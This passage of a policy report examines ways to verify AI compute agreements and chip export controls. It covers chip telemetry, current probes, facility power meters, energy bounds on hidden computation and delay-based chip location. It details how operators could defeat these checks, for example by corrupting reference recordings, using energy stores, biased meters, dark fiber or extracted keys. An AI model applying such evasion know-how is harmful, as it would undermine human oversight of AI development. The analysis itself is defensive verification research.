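| 6. National intelligence | evidence from spying | other countries can't easily check it |

A verifier can add analog sensors to existing data centers and get readings that don't pass through the operator's software. But it can't confirm from power readings that the work the operator declared is genuine, so it would also re-run random parts of that work on separate, trusted computers. The sensors would then help show that the chips did little else, a check that Baker and colleagues call *compute accounting*.

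One version of compute accounting counts the hours that the chips were active. Suppose 1,000 chips run for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. Each can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the verifier assumes that good software reaches half of that. If the operator declares 10²⁴ operations, they account for

*10²⁴ / (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5) ≈ 556,000 chip-hours*

and the operator has to explain the other 23%. But if the operator's software secretly reaches 60% of the maximum, the declared work takes only 463,000 chip-hours. The difference of 93,000 is then available for hidden work. (The figures are illustrative.) Baker and colleagues note that real software reaches anything from below 1% to around 90%, so the verifier has to estimate this figure on the high side.

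A verifier could also estimate the number of operations from the energy the chips used, or check whether the pattern of power use over time fits the declared work. Baker and colleagues expect significant errors with any of these methods. They think analog sensors suit agreements where a small share of undeclared computation would do little harm.

### Four studies of hidden training

Four studies from 2026 tested whether power use and similar signals can reveal training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari) used counters that Nvidia chips report about themselves. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp) used a current probe clamped around a chip's supply cable. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson) used the same kind of probe but compared its readings with recordings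 of permitted work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham) looked for training in the simulated power use of a whole data center.

| Sensor | Data | Main result | False alarms | Result against disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's own counters (June) | real: 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, about 117 GPU-hours | 98.2% accuracy | 3.06% of windows | 43–87% detected for the hardest disguises, if new to the classifier |
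| Probe and classifier (September) | real: 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings from one H200 GPU | 97% accuracy | included in the accuracy figure | at least 99% detected for three disguises, 48–88% for a fourth |
| Probe and recordings of permitted work (November) | real: 62 runs on one H200 GPU, 23.4 hours | at least 99.9% of training windows detected | one alarm in 8.8 hours | at least 99.9% of windows and all 188 hidden episodes detected |
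| Facility meter (October) | simulated | at least 96% of training detected | 1% of windows | as little as 27% of windows detected, but at least 87% of runs within a day |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the studies used different disguises and different window lengths. A window lasted 30 seconds in the June study, five seconds in the September and November studies, and five minutes in the simulation.

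### Counters that the operator's software can forge

Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters once a second, including power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use, and gave the readings to a *random forest*, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its false-alarm rate was 3.06%, and a day contains 2,880 half-minute windows, so a chip that did only permitted work would cause about 88 false flags a day. A verifier would therefore have to look for repeated flags.

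Over five rounds, the researchers invented new ways to disguise training and then taught the classifier to recognize them. Once it had seen examples, it caught even the hardest disguises every time. Disguised training was easier to detect when spread over several GPUs, with detection rates of at least 99.6% even for new disguises. This is encouraging because the largest models need thousands of chips.

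These results apply to two kinds of adversary. A customer who rents chips from a cloud company controls only their own programs, so the company can read the counters itself. But the owner of the chips controls all the software and could make it return invented values or replay readings from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that some hardware protection prevents this.

They list three requirements for the protection: a way of reading the counters that the operator can't alter, signed telemetry that includes a fresh random number to expose replays, and attestation of the monitoring software. The chip would also have to sign the counters before the operator's software could change them.

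The 98.2% figure is thus good evidence for a cloud company monitoring its customers. For a verifier monitoring the chips' owner, it is evidence of what would be possible if somebody built the protection. Retrofitting that protection may be expensive. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current AI chips are robust, and calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

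### A probe on the chip's supply cable

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the changing current in the supply cable of an Nvidia H200 with a Rogowski coil, so they did not rely on the chip's software. They took about ten million samples a second for five seconds at a time. They recorded 17 language models, each during inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting. The classifier had to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work. On models it had not seen before, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false detections, averaged 0.955 out of 1.

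Training was distinguishable mainly by the *optimizer update*, the part of each training step in which the chip changes the model's parameters. The chip draws less power during the update, and inference has no equivalent. Almost all of the signal's power was below 20,000 Hz, so a slower recorder might be enough. When the researchers cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, the F1 score fell only to 0.928.

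The researchers tested each disguise with a classifier that had seen examples of the other three. The classifier caught one disguise only 48–88% of the time, but adding a rule aimed at the optimizer update raised the rate to at least 98%. They set the rule so that it caused no new false alarms in their own recordings, but it caused some in recordings they had set aside. All four disguises slowed training, by 28% to 69%.

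An operator can't forge these readings in software. Someone with access to the cable could still disturb the coil or its electronics. Gargiulo and Kulp say the verifier would need physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring. Because a Rogowski coil can't measure steady current, the probe can reveal patterns but not the total energy a chip has used.

### Comparing a chip with its own past

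A classifier needs examples of forbidden work, including the disguises an operator might use. Scher and Thiergart suggested instead that inspectors record the chip's activity during permitted work and later flag anything that looks different.

Kimpson tested this on an H200 with a Rogowski probe. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. A program learned what the probe's readings looked like during this work, then scored each later window by how unusual it was. To keep a single odd window from triggering an alarm, the monitor required three out of five consecutive windows, starting one second apart, to score above a threshold.

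During a test day, the monitor detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among permitted inference. The episodes lasted from about five seconds to four minutes, and the median delay before an alarm was three seconds.

The false-alarm figure is uncertain because nearly all of the 8.8 hours of permitted work was idle time, and only about half an hour was text generation. There were no false alarms during that half hour, but with so little data, the true rate on a busy chip could be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 100 alarms an hour in a data center with 1,000 separately monitored chips.

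An alarm from this monitor means that the work is undeclared, not that it is training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during non-AI work, so inspectors would have to investigate the cause of each alarm. But it is less likely than a classifier to miss training that resembles some other kind of AI work. Kimpson also fitted two classifiers to Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and tested them on the new data. One flagged all the permitted prompt reading as training, and the other missed one disguised training run entirely.

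The experiment used one GPU and a model with only 168 million parameters, and the disguises did not adapt to the monitor. An operator serving many different models would also have to declare far more kinds of work, and inspectors would have to record each one.

### A corrupted recording and a silent monitor

This kind of monitoring depends on recordings of permitted work, which the inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. Kimpson's monitor learned what permitted work looks like from one set of recordings, and its alarm threshold was set so that 5% of the windows in a second set scored above it.

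If both sets leave out a permitted activity, the mistake is easy to notice. When Kimpson left out idle time and prompt reading, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time on the test day.

Adding training to the recordings had the opposite effect. The threshold set contained 340 windows, or about 28 minutes of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or a minute and a half, the monitor's detection rate for one disguised training run fell to zero. Training made up 5% of the new threshold set, which raised the threshold to the level of the training scores. A higher threshold also means fewer alarms on permitted work, so the verifier would see nothing wrong.

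An honest mistake can do the same damage. In another test, the data used to set the threshold included idle time, but the program had not learned what idle time looked like. It therefore gave idle windows high scores, which raised the threshold. The monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and produced no false alarms.

Inspectors can test a monitor by asking the operator to run some training openly. The monitor with the idle-time mistake would fail, because it flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows, while the working monitor flagged 100%. But the monitor with 18 added windows would pass, because it flagged more than 99% of ordinary training even though it missed the disguised run. The test therefore has to use training that resembles permitted work as closely as the training an operator might hide.

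Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and spread them over several sessions. A reference made from a few minutes of one session flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days. Nuclear warhead inspectors face the same problem, because they have to establish that a template is genuine before comparing a warhead with it.

### One meter for a whole data center

Putting a probe on every chip could require millions of probes. Kimpson and colleagues asked whether a single meter on a data center's electricity supply could detect training instead.

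When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results, about once a second. They draw less power during the exchange, so the data center's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Inference for many users has no common rhythm. The frequency of the training rhythm drifts over time, so the researchers used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

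The meter doesn't have to be very fast. It needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over *τ* seconds reduces a wave of frequency *f* to

*|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|*

of its original size. For a rhythm of one cycle per second, averaging over half a second leaves 64% of the wave. Averaging over a full second leaves nothing, because the highs and lows cancel.

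Eight disguises changed how the data center scheduled its training, but only one substantially weakened detection. Its strongest form hid 73% of the five-minute windows. A test that accumulated evidence over a day's 288 windows still detected 87% of the simulated runs, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand per run. Monitoring for longer would not have detected most of the remaining runs. In an experiment with a small model, the strongest form required 93% more computation to reach the same result, and another form required 267% more. It is unknown whether the disguise would require as much extra computation for the largest models.

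The simulation of training relies on published measurements of power use in data centers. Kimpson and colleagues built the simulation of inference without real measurements to compare it with. Some permitted work may also have a regular rhythm and trigger false alarms. The results are a good reason to try such a meter in a real data center, but they aren't evidence that it would work there.

The researchers also point out that an operator could install a battery or other energy store between the chips and the meter, which would smooth out the rhythm without slowing the training. A data center might have one for legitimate reasons, since grid operators dislike loads that swing every second. The researchers suggest putting a meter between the store and the chips, or on the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in the same rhythm. If the stores are inside the server racks, the verifier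 needs meters there too.

### How much computation an energy reading can hide

A meter that measures total energy could limit how much hidden work is possible, whatever its pattern, since every operation uses some energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated this limit. They describe a chip's power as

*P = rF + P₀*

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy per operation and *P₀* is the power used for everything else. The difficulty is that *r* varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. Many cheap operations can use the same power as a few expensive ones, so a power reading alone doesn't determine *F*.

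Over an observation period, the total energy is

*E = rD + qX + E₀*

Here *D* is the number of declared operations, *X* is the number of hidden ones, *q* is the energy per hidden operation and *E₀* is the energy for everything else. The verifier knows only that *r* lies between *r_lo* and *r_hi*, and *E₀* between *E_lo* and *E_hi*. The most energy that honest work could need, the *honest ceiling*, is therefore

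*H = r_hi·D + E_hi*

The verifier has no reason for suspicion unless *E* is greater than *H*. A cheating operator has the most room when the declared work and everything else use as little energy as possible. That leaves enough energy for

*X ≤ [(r_hi − r_lo)·D + (E_hi − E_lo)] / q*

hidden operations, where *q* now stands for the lowest possible cost of a hidden operation. Let *M* be the number of operations the chip could perform in the period if it ran at full speed in the declared number format, and let *h = D/M* be the share taken up by declared work. Dividing by *M* gives

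*X/M ≤ s·h + b*, with *s = (r_hi − r_lo)/q* and *b = (E_hi − E_lo)/(qM)*

More declared work provides more cover. But it also leaves less time for hidden work, which gives a second limit:

*X/M ≤ γ(1 − h)*

The factor *γ* is 2 if the hidden work uses a number format that runs twice as fast. The operator can hide the most when the two limits are equal, and at that point the hidden share is

*β = γ(s + b)/(s + γ)*

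Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on Nvidia A100 chips. Declared operations used 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, and the lowest-energy hidden ones used 0.51, so *s* is about 2.14. The power for everything else varied by 41.2 watts, so *b* is about 0.26. With *γ* = 2, *β* is 2 × 2.40/4.14, or 1.16. So the operator might hide more operations than the chip could perform in the declared format over the whole period, because the hidden work uses the faster format.

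That figure is a worst case, since it assumes that every condition favors the operator at once. To find out how much work could actually be hidden, the researchers ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work. The hidden work reached 0.41. With an accurate meter and a check of the declared number format, the true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. Even 0.41 would allow a lot of hidden computation.

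The limit becomes much tighter if the verifier knows more. Each row below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| The meter is accurate, and the declared work really ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work at the same clock speed and measures its energy cost to within 0.05 picojoules per operation | 0.34 |
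| Hidden work costs at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, as in two tests with part of a real language model | 0.071 |
| The chip is busy throughout, so its power for everything else varies less | 0.059 |

The second row isn't achievable today because verifiers have no trustworthy way to check the clock speed of someone else's chip. Without that check, re-running the work improves *β* only to about 1. The third row is an assumption about what the operator wants to compute, and the 0.51 in the first calculation came from operations that computed nothing useful. The 0.059 therefore shows how much the extra knowledge would help, but a verifier couldn't rely on it as a limit now.

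The measurements came from the chips' own power counter, which was reasonable because nobody in the laboratory was cheating. A separate meter would also measure losses in the power supply and perhaps the cooling, which would add uncertainty. Nobody has worked out the limit for a data center with many chips.

### A meter that reads 5% low

All of these figures assume that the meter is accurate. Random errors average out over a long period, but a constant bias doesn't. Kimpson and colleagues don't calculate what happens if the meter reads low, so the following arithmetic extends their formulas and is not a published result.

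If the meter misses a fraction *ε* of the energy, it shows *(1 − ε)E*. The verifier then becomes suspicious only when *(1 − ε)E* is greater than *H*, so the operator can use up to

*E = H/(1 − ε) = H + [ε/(1 − ε)]·H*

If a meter reads low by a fraction *ε*, the operator can use *ε/(1 − ε)* more energy than honest work could need before the reading exceeds that maximum. For a meter that reads 5% low, that is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. If honest work could need at most 1,000 kilowatt-hours, the operator can use about 1,053.

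Including this extra energy in the formula raises *s* by *[ε/(1 − ε)]·r_hi/q* and *b* by *[ε/(1 − ε)]·E_hi/(qM)*. With the A100 figures from the first row of the table, *s* rises from 2.14 to 2.36, *b* from 0.26 to 0.29, and *β* from 1.16 to 1.22. The change is small because the limit was already weak.

The same bias weakens a tight limit far more. If the declared work is of the most energy-intensive kind, the bias raises the 0.34 in the second row to about 0.53 and the 0.059 in the last row to about 0.11. With the least energy-intensive declared work, the 0.059 rises to about 0.09. Nobody has shown that the single-chip result applies to a data center with 10,000 identical chips, but if it did, hidden work equal to the full output of about 590 chips could go undetected with an accurate meter, and about 1,100 with the biased one. A verifier that re-runs the operator's work therefore also needs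 a very accurate meter.

### Hidden cables, enclosures and second meters

If 5% of the electricity reaches the chips by a route that bypasses the meter, even an accurate meter will miss it. Baker and colleagues mention hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and they suggest inspections to look for them. Inspectors could also check the building during construction, as nuclear inspectors do, to confirm that it matches its plans.

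The verifier can also check heat, because nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat. If the metered power should warm the cooling water by 10 °C, an extra 5% of unmetered power would warm it by 10.5 °C at the same flow. To detect the difference, the verifier would need an accurate flow meter and thermometers accurate to a fraction of a degree. The operator could tamper with those too, or cool the extra chips separately, so this check works better against a large hidden supply than a small one.

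A second meter helps most if it measures at a different point. Suppose one meter measures all the power that enters the building and others measure each server rack. A secret cable that bypasses only the building meter would make the racks and cooling seem to use more power than the building receives. To avoid this contradiction, the operator would have to bypass the rack meters as well. Two identical meters side by side would both miss the cable and might share the same flaw.

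Enclosures can protect the meters and their wiring. Baker and colleagues think a case that reveals tampering is much easier to build than one that prevents it, but it is useful only if somebody inspects it. They propose inspecting a random sample of cases and adding security cameras. An operator that supplied its own meters could still alter them before anyone sealed the case, as the SenTrojan researchers did with other sensors.

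To reassure an operator who fears hidden spying equipment, Baker and colleagues suggest publishing the designs, letting the operator take apart a random sample of the devices, and keeping the rest off the internet. Inspectors would read the stored data on site under the operator's supervision, as they do at nuclear facilities.

Keeping errors small might require a sensor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect operators to be able to get around analog sensors until there has been substantial research and testing. Scher and Thiergart think that identifying work from its power use would probably be difficult against a determined state. They consider it more feasible if inspectors have temporary access to the operator's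 code, and they argue that physical inspections can often make up for technology that isn't ready.

A verifier could also combine meters with a record of the data that enters and leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep this record without either side having to trust the other's processors, though it still relies on physical monitoring to rule out hidden connections. The record would make it harder to smuggle out a secretly trained model, even if the power readings had missed the training. But neither method can detect chips in a building that the verifier doesn't know about.

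## Checking where AI chips are

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022. Smugglers get around the restrictions by buying chips where the sale is legal and then moving them to restricted countries. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* reports one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China this way in 2024 and 2025. The true number is uncertain because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

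A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions a Bloomberg report on more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, that went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, has too few staff to follow every sale.

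Inspectors can also be deceived on site. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe the indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly sent servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the right labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

A government that can't tell where chips end up may restrict sales to every country that smugglers use. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that reliable location reports could let exporters keep selling to those countries.

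### A GPS receiver in the operator's building

A signed position from a GPS receiver beside the chip wouldn't prove where the chip is. Satellite signals rarely get through a data center's roof, so the receiver would need an outside antenna and a cable, and it would compute the antenna's position rather than the chip's. As on a ship, the operator could also relay genuine signals from a permitted place, even if the receiver checks Galileo's signatures.

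Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, told Tavenner that GPS-based methods are not secure enough. The same goes for video inspections, inventory software, mailing chips in for inspection, and guessing a chip's location from the networks it connects to. CSET found only two methods good enough: physical inspections and timing a signal's trip to the chip and back.

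### Timing a signed reply

The timing method, *delay-based location*, works as follows:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a long random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the timer when the reply arrives, then checks the signature with the chip's public key.

The random number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The signal has to travel both ways within the measured time, so the distance *d* between server and chip satisfies

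*d ≤ v(t − p)/2*

where *v* is the signal's speed, *t* is the measured time and *p* is the shortest time in which the chip can sign. If the verifier doesn't know *p*, the safe choice is zero.

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond. If a reply arrives one millisecond after the request was sent, the chip is at most 150 km away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Light in ordinary optical fiber is about a third slower, which reduces the limit to about 100 km.

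A LiDAR does the same calculation with its own pulses. An attacker can fool some LiDARs by firing a false pulse early, but here an early reply would need a valid signature on a number the chip hasn't yet received.

The server also needs only one clock, and an ordinary one is accurate enough. If it runs fast by ten parts in a million, its error over a millisecond is ten nanoseconds, or 1.5 metres of distance.

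Most of the uncertainty comes from indirect cable routes and processing delays. If a chip is 100 km from the server but the cable between them is 160 km long, the round trip takes 1.6 milliseconds. If signing and network equipment add another 0.4 milliseconds, the total is 2 milliseconds, and the verifier can conclude only that the chip is within 200 km of the server. Repeating the measurement helps with random delays, such as those from busy networks, because a single fast reply is enough to show that the chip is near, but it doesn't reduce the delay from a long cable route.

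### Narrowing the area with several servers

One server limits the chip's position to a circle. With several servers, the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

Suppose three servers stand at the corners of a triangle with sides of 300 km, and the chip is in the middle, 173 km from each. Over straight fiber, a reply would take 1.73 milliseconds. The table shows how large an area the chip could be in if the replies take slightly longer, assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in fiber.

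| Servers used | Possible area if replies take 2 ms | Possible area if replies take 2.5 ms |
|---|---|---|
| One | 126,000 km² | 196,000 km² |
| Two | 18,000 km² | 56,000 km² |
| Three | 3,300 km² | 25,000 km² |

An extra half-millisecond makes the three-server area more than seven times as large. Servers therefore have to be close to the chips and well connected to them.

The figures also hold only if the operator has nothing faster than ordinary fiber. A radio link through the air carries signals at almost the speed of light. If the verifier allows for that, a 2-millisecond reply could come from 300 km away, and the area for three servers grows from 3,300 to about 63,000 km². Only the larger area is certain to contain the chip whatever equipment the operator owns.

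### Added delay and faster cables

An operator can easily delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer than the speed of light allows. For example, if a smuggled chip in Shanghai has to answer a server in Singapore, about 3,800 km away, the signal needs at least 25 milliseconds for the round trip, or 38 in fiber. A relay in Singapore wouldn't help, because it can't sign the server's number itself and has to forward it to Shanghai.

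The verifier should make the operator prove that the chip is near a permitted place. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, and if the verifier accepted slow replies, a smuggler could blame the delay on a bad connection.

Surrounding the permitted place with servers makes the test stronger. Suppose the chip is really at *P* and its operator claims it is at *Q*, inside a triangle of servers. At least one server must be closer to *Q* than to *P*, because if all three were on *P*'s side of the line halfway between the two points, the whole triangle would be too, and it couldn't contain *Q*. The chip at *P* can't reply to that server as quickly as a chip at *Q* should. In practice, the verifier has to allow extra time for routing and signing, so the method can't catch small moves.

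Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could also shorten the delay by using *dark fiber*, spare optical cable that a customer can rent for private use. This could mislead a verifier who estimates distance from typical internet speeds, even though the signal stays within the physical limit. Suppose ordinary connections in a region take 2 milliseconds to cover 100 km and back. The verifier would conclude that a chip replying in 2 milliseconds is 100 km away, but with a straight private cable it could be 200 km away.

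The main advantage of the timing check over a signed GPS position is that the delay added by a relay makes the operator's claim harder to support. The server's clock measures the whole trip, so any relay increases the distance limit. A GPS receiver treats a relay's delay as an error in its own clock, so the false position still looks exact. The timing check also combines the signature and the physical test in the same exchange, whereas a signed GPS position only records an earlier measurement that the operator could have falsified.

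*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, similarly concludes that delay-based location is harder to falsify than GPS and, although much less precise, is precise enough to help enforce export controls.

### The signing key and the servers

The timing check locates whatever device holds the signing key. If an operator extracts the key from a chip, a small computer in Singapore can answer the server while the chip runs in Shanghai. The manufacturer has to build the key into the chip so that nobody can copy it. It also has to give every chip a different key, because a single chip in Singapore could otherwise answer for a thousand others with the same key.

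Giving each chip its own key also makes cheating more expensive, because an attacker has to extract a key for every chip. The equipment used to extract a key from an obsolete TPM, as described earlier, cost far more than a single AI chip. But the equipment is reusable, and later extractions might be much faster. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against physical tampering as an open problem, since the attackers might include governments.

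The Super Micro replicas would have failed this test if the inspectors had used it, because a dummy with the right sticker has no key to sign the number with. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and then having a switched-on chip prove its identity cryptographically.

The servers have to be trustworthy too. Someone who controls a server can make it report any response time. And if a smuggler secretly moved a server from Singapore to Shanghai, chips in Shanghai would answer it quickly, and the verifier would conclude that they were in Singapore.

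Avellar and Grunewald expect chip manufacturers to set up the servers. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends giving the job to a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET's proposal seems better, because manufacturers earn money from sales that the servers might show to be illegal.

The method also works only while a chip is switched on and connected. It can't track a chip on a ship or in a warehouse, and a smuggler can keep one off the public internet permanently. A missing reply therefore has to lead to an inspection. To know which replies are missing, the verifier needs a register of every chip and its permitted location, updated when chips are resold.

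### The H100 prototype and NVIDIA's software

Avellar and Grunewald report a successful but rudimentary prototype of delay-based location on NVIDIA's H100 chip. The prototype is evidence that an existing chip can answer such challenges, but weaker evidence that the answers can locate it precisely, because they give no accuracy figure. NVIDIA has since confirmed that it is developing its own version, which estimates a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers.

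NVIDIA announced a related tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers install a small program on their servers that reports the condition and location of their chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, the tool uses telemetry and communication delays. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in two years.

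How much the tool proves depends on the chip. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA supports attestation in Fleet Intelligence only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. For the older H100, the tool relies on a program running on the operator's computer, which the operator could alter. NVIDIA has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to companies that refuse.

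Voltgrid News also reports CSET's estimate that timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 32 km and back through fiber, so even a small unexplained delay would make the location less accurate. An accuracy of 32 km is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not two data centers in the same city or two nearby sites on opposite sides of a border.

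The running costs would be modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. If the servers checked a million chips, that would be $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year. In more than ten million scenarios simulated by CSET, physical inspections never found more smuggled chips per dollar than timing checks did. CSET still recommends inspections to follow up suspicious results, since a timing check can't show what is in the building.

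### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the act would require high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

The bill leaves the method open, calling for location verification "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", as Avellar and Grunewald quote it. Delay-based location is one possibility. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists two others, inspections of facilities and declarations by companies. The choice of method matters because a declaration is only as reliable as the company that makes it.

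The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. By November, senators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a 3 December Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supports a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. The quoted report doesn't name the bills. The Chip Security Act had not become law by 3 December.

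### Objections on accuracy, security and privacy

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm his account. The H100 prototype is strong evidence that the basic method is feasible, but it doesn't show that the method would work reliably on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners want to defeat it.

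Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location reveals little by itself. A chip in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company, or it might belong to a middleman with ties to China. This is correct, and more accurate location checks wouldn't fix the problem. A customer in China can also use a permitted chip in Singapore over the internet. Governments need other checks for that, such as finding out who owns the company that rents the chip. But smuggling involves moving chips, and a location check makes that harder.

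Supporters concede that a determined attacker could defeat the check, but argue that it would still produce leads for investigators and force smugglers to spend money on evasion. CSET accepts this argument but adds that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. The check would probably work best against resellers who move ordinary servers and cannot extract a key, though a government that wanted the chips badly enough could pay to extract it.

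Critics fear the bill would let the US government monitor foreign customers, and some compare it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Supporters reply that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A timing check also doesn't require access to the customer's data, and it doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

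This reply is weaker if the government adopts CSET's recommendation to make a single body responsible for knowing where every chip should be. CSET prefers this because it would stay clear who is responsible for a chip after it is resold. But that body, which could be BIS, would have a list of all the world's large AI data centers that use American chips. Foreign customers might object to the list even if the timing checks revealed nothing else.
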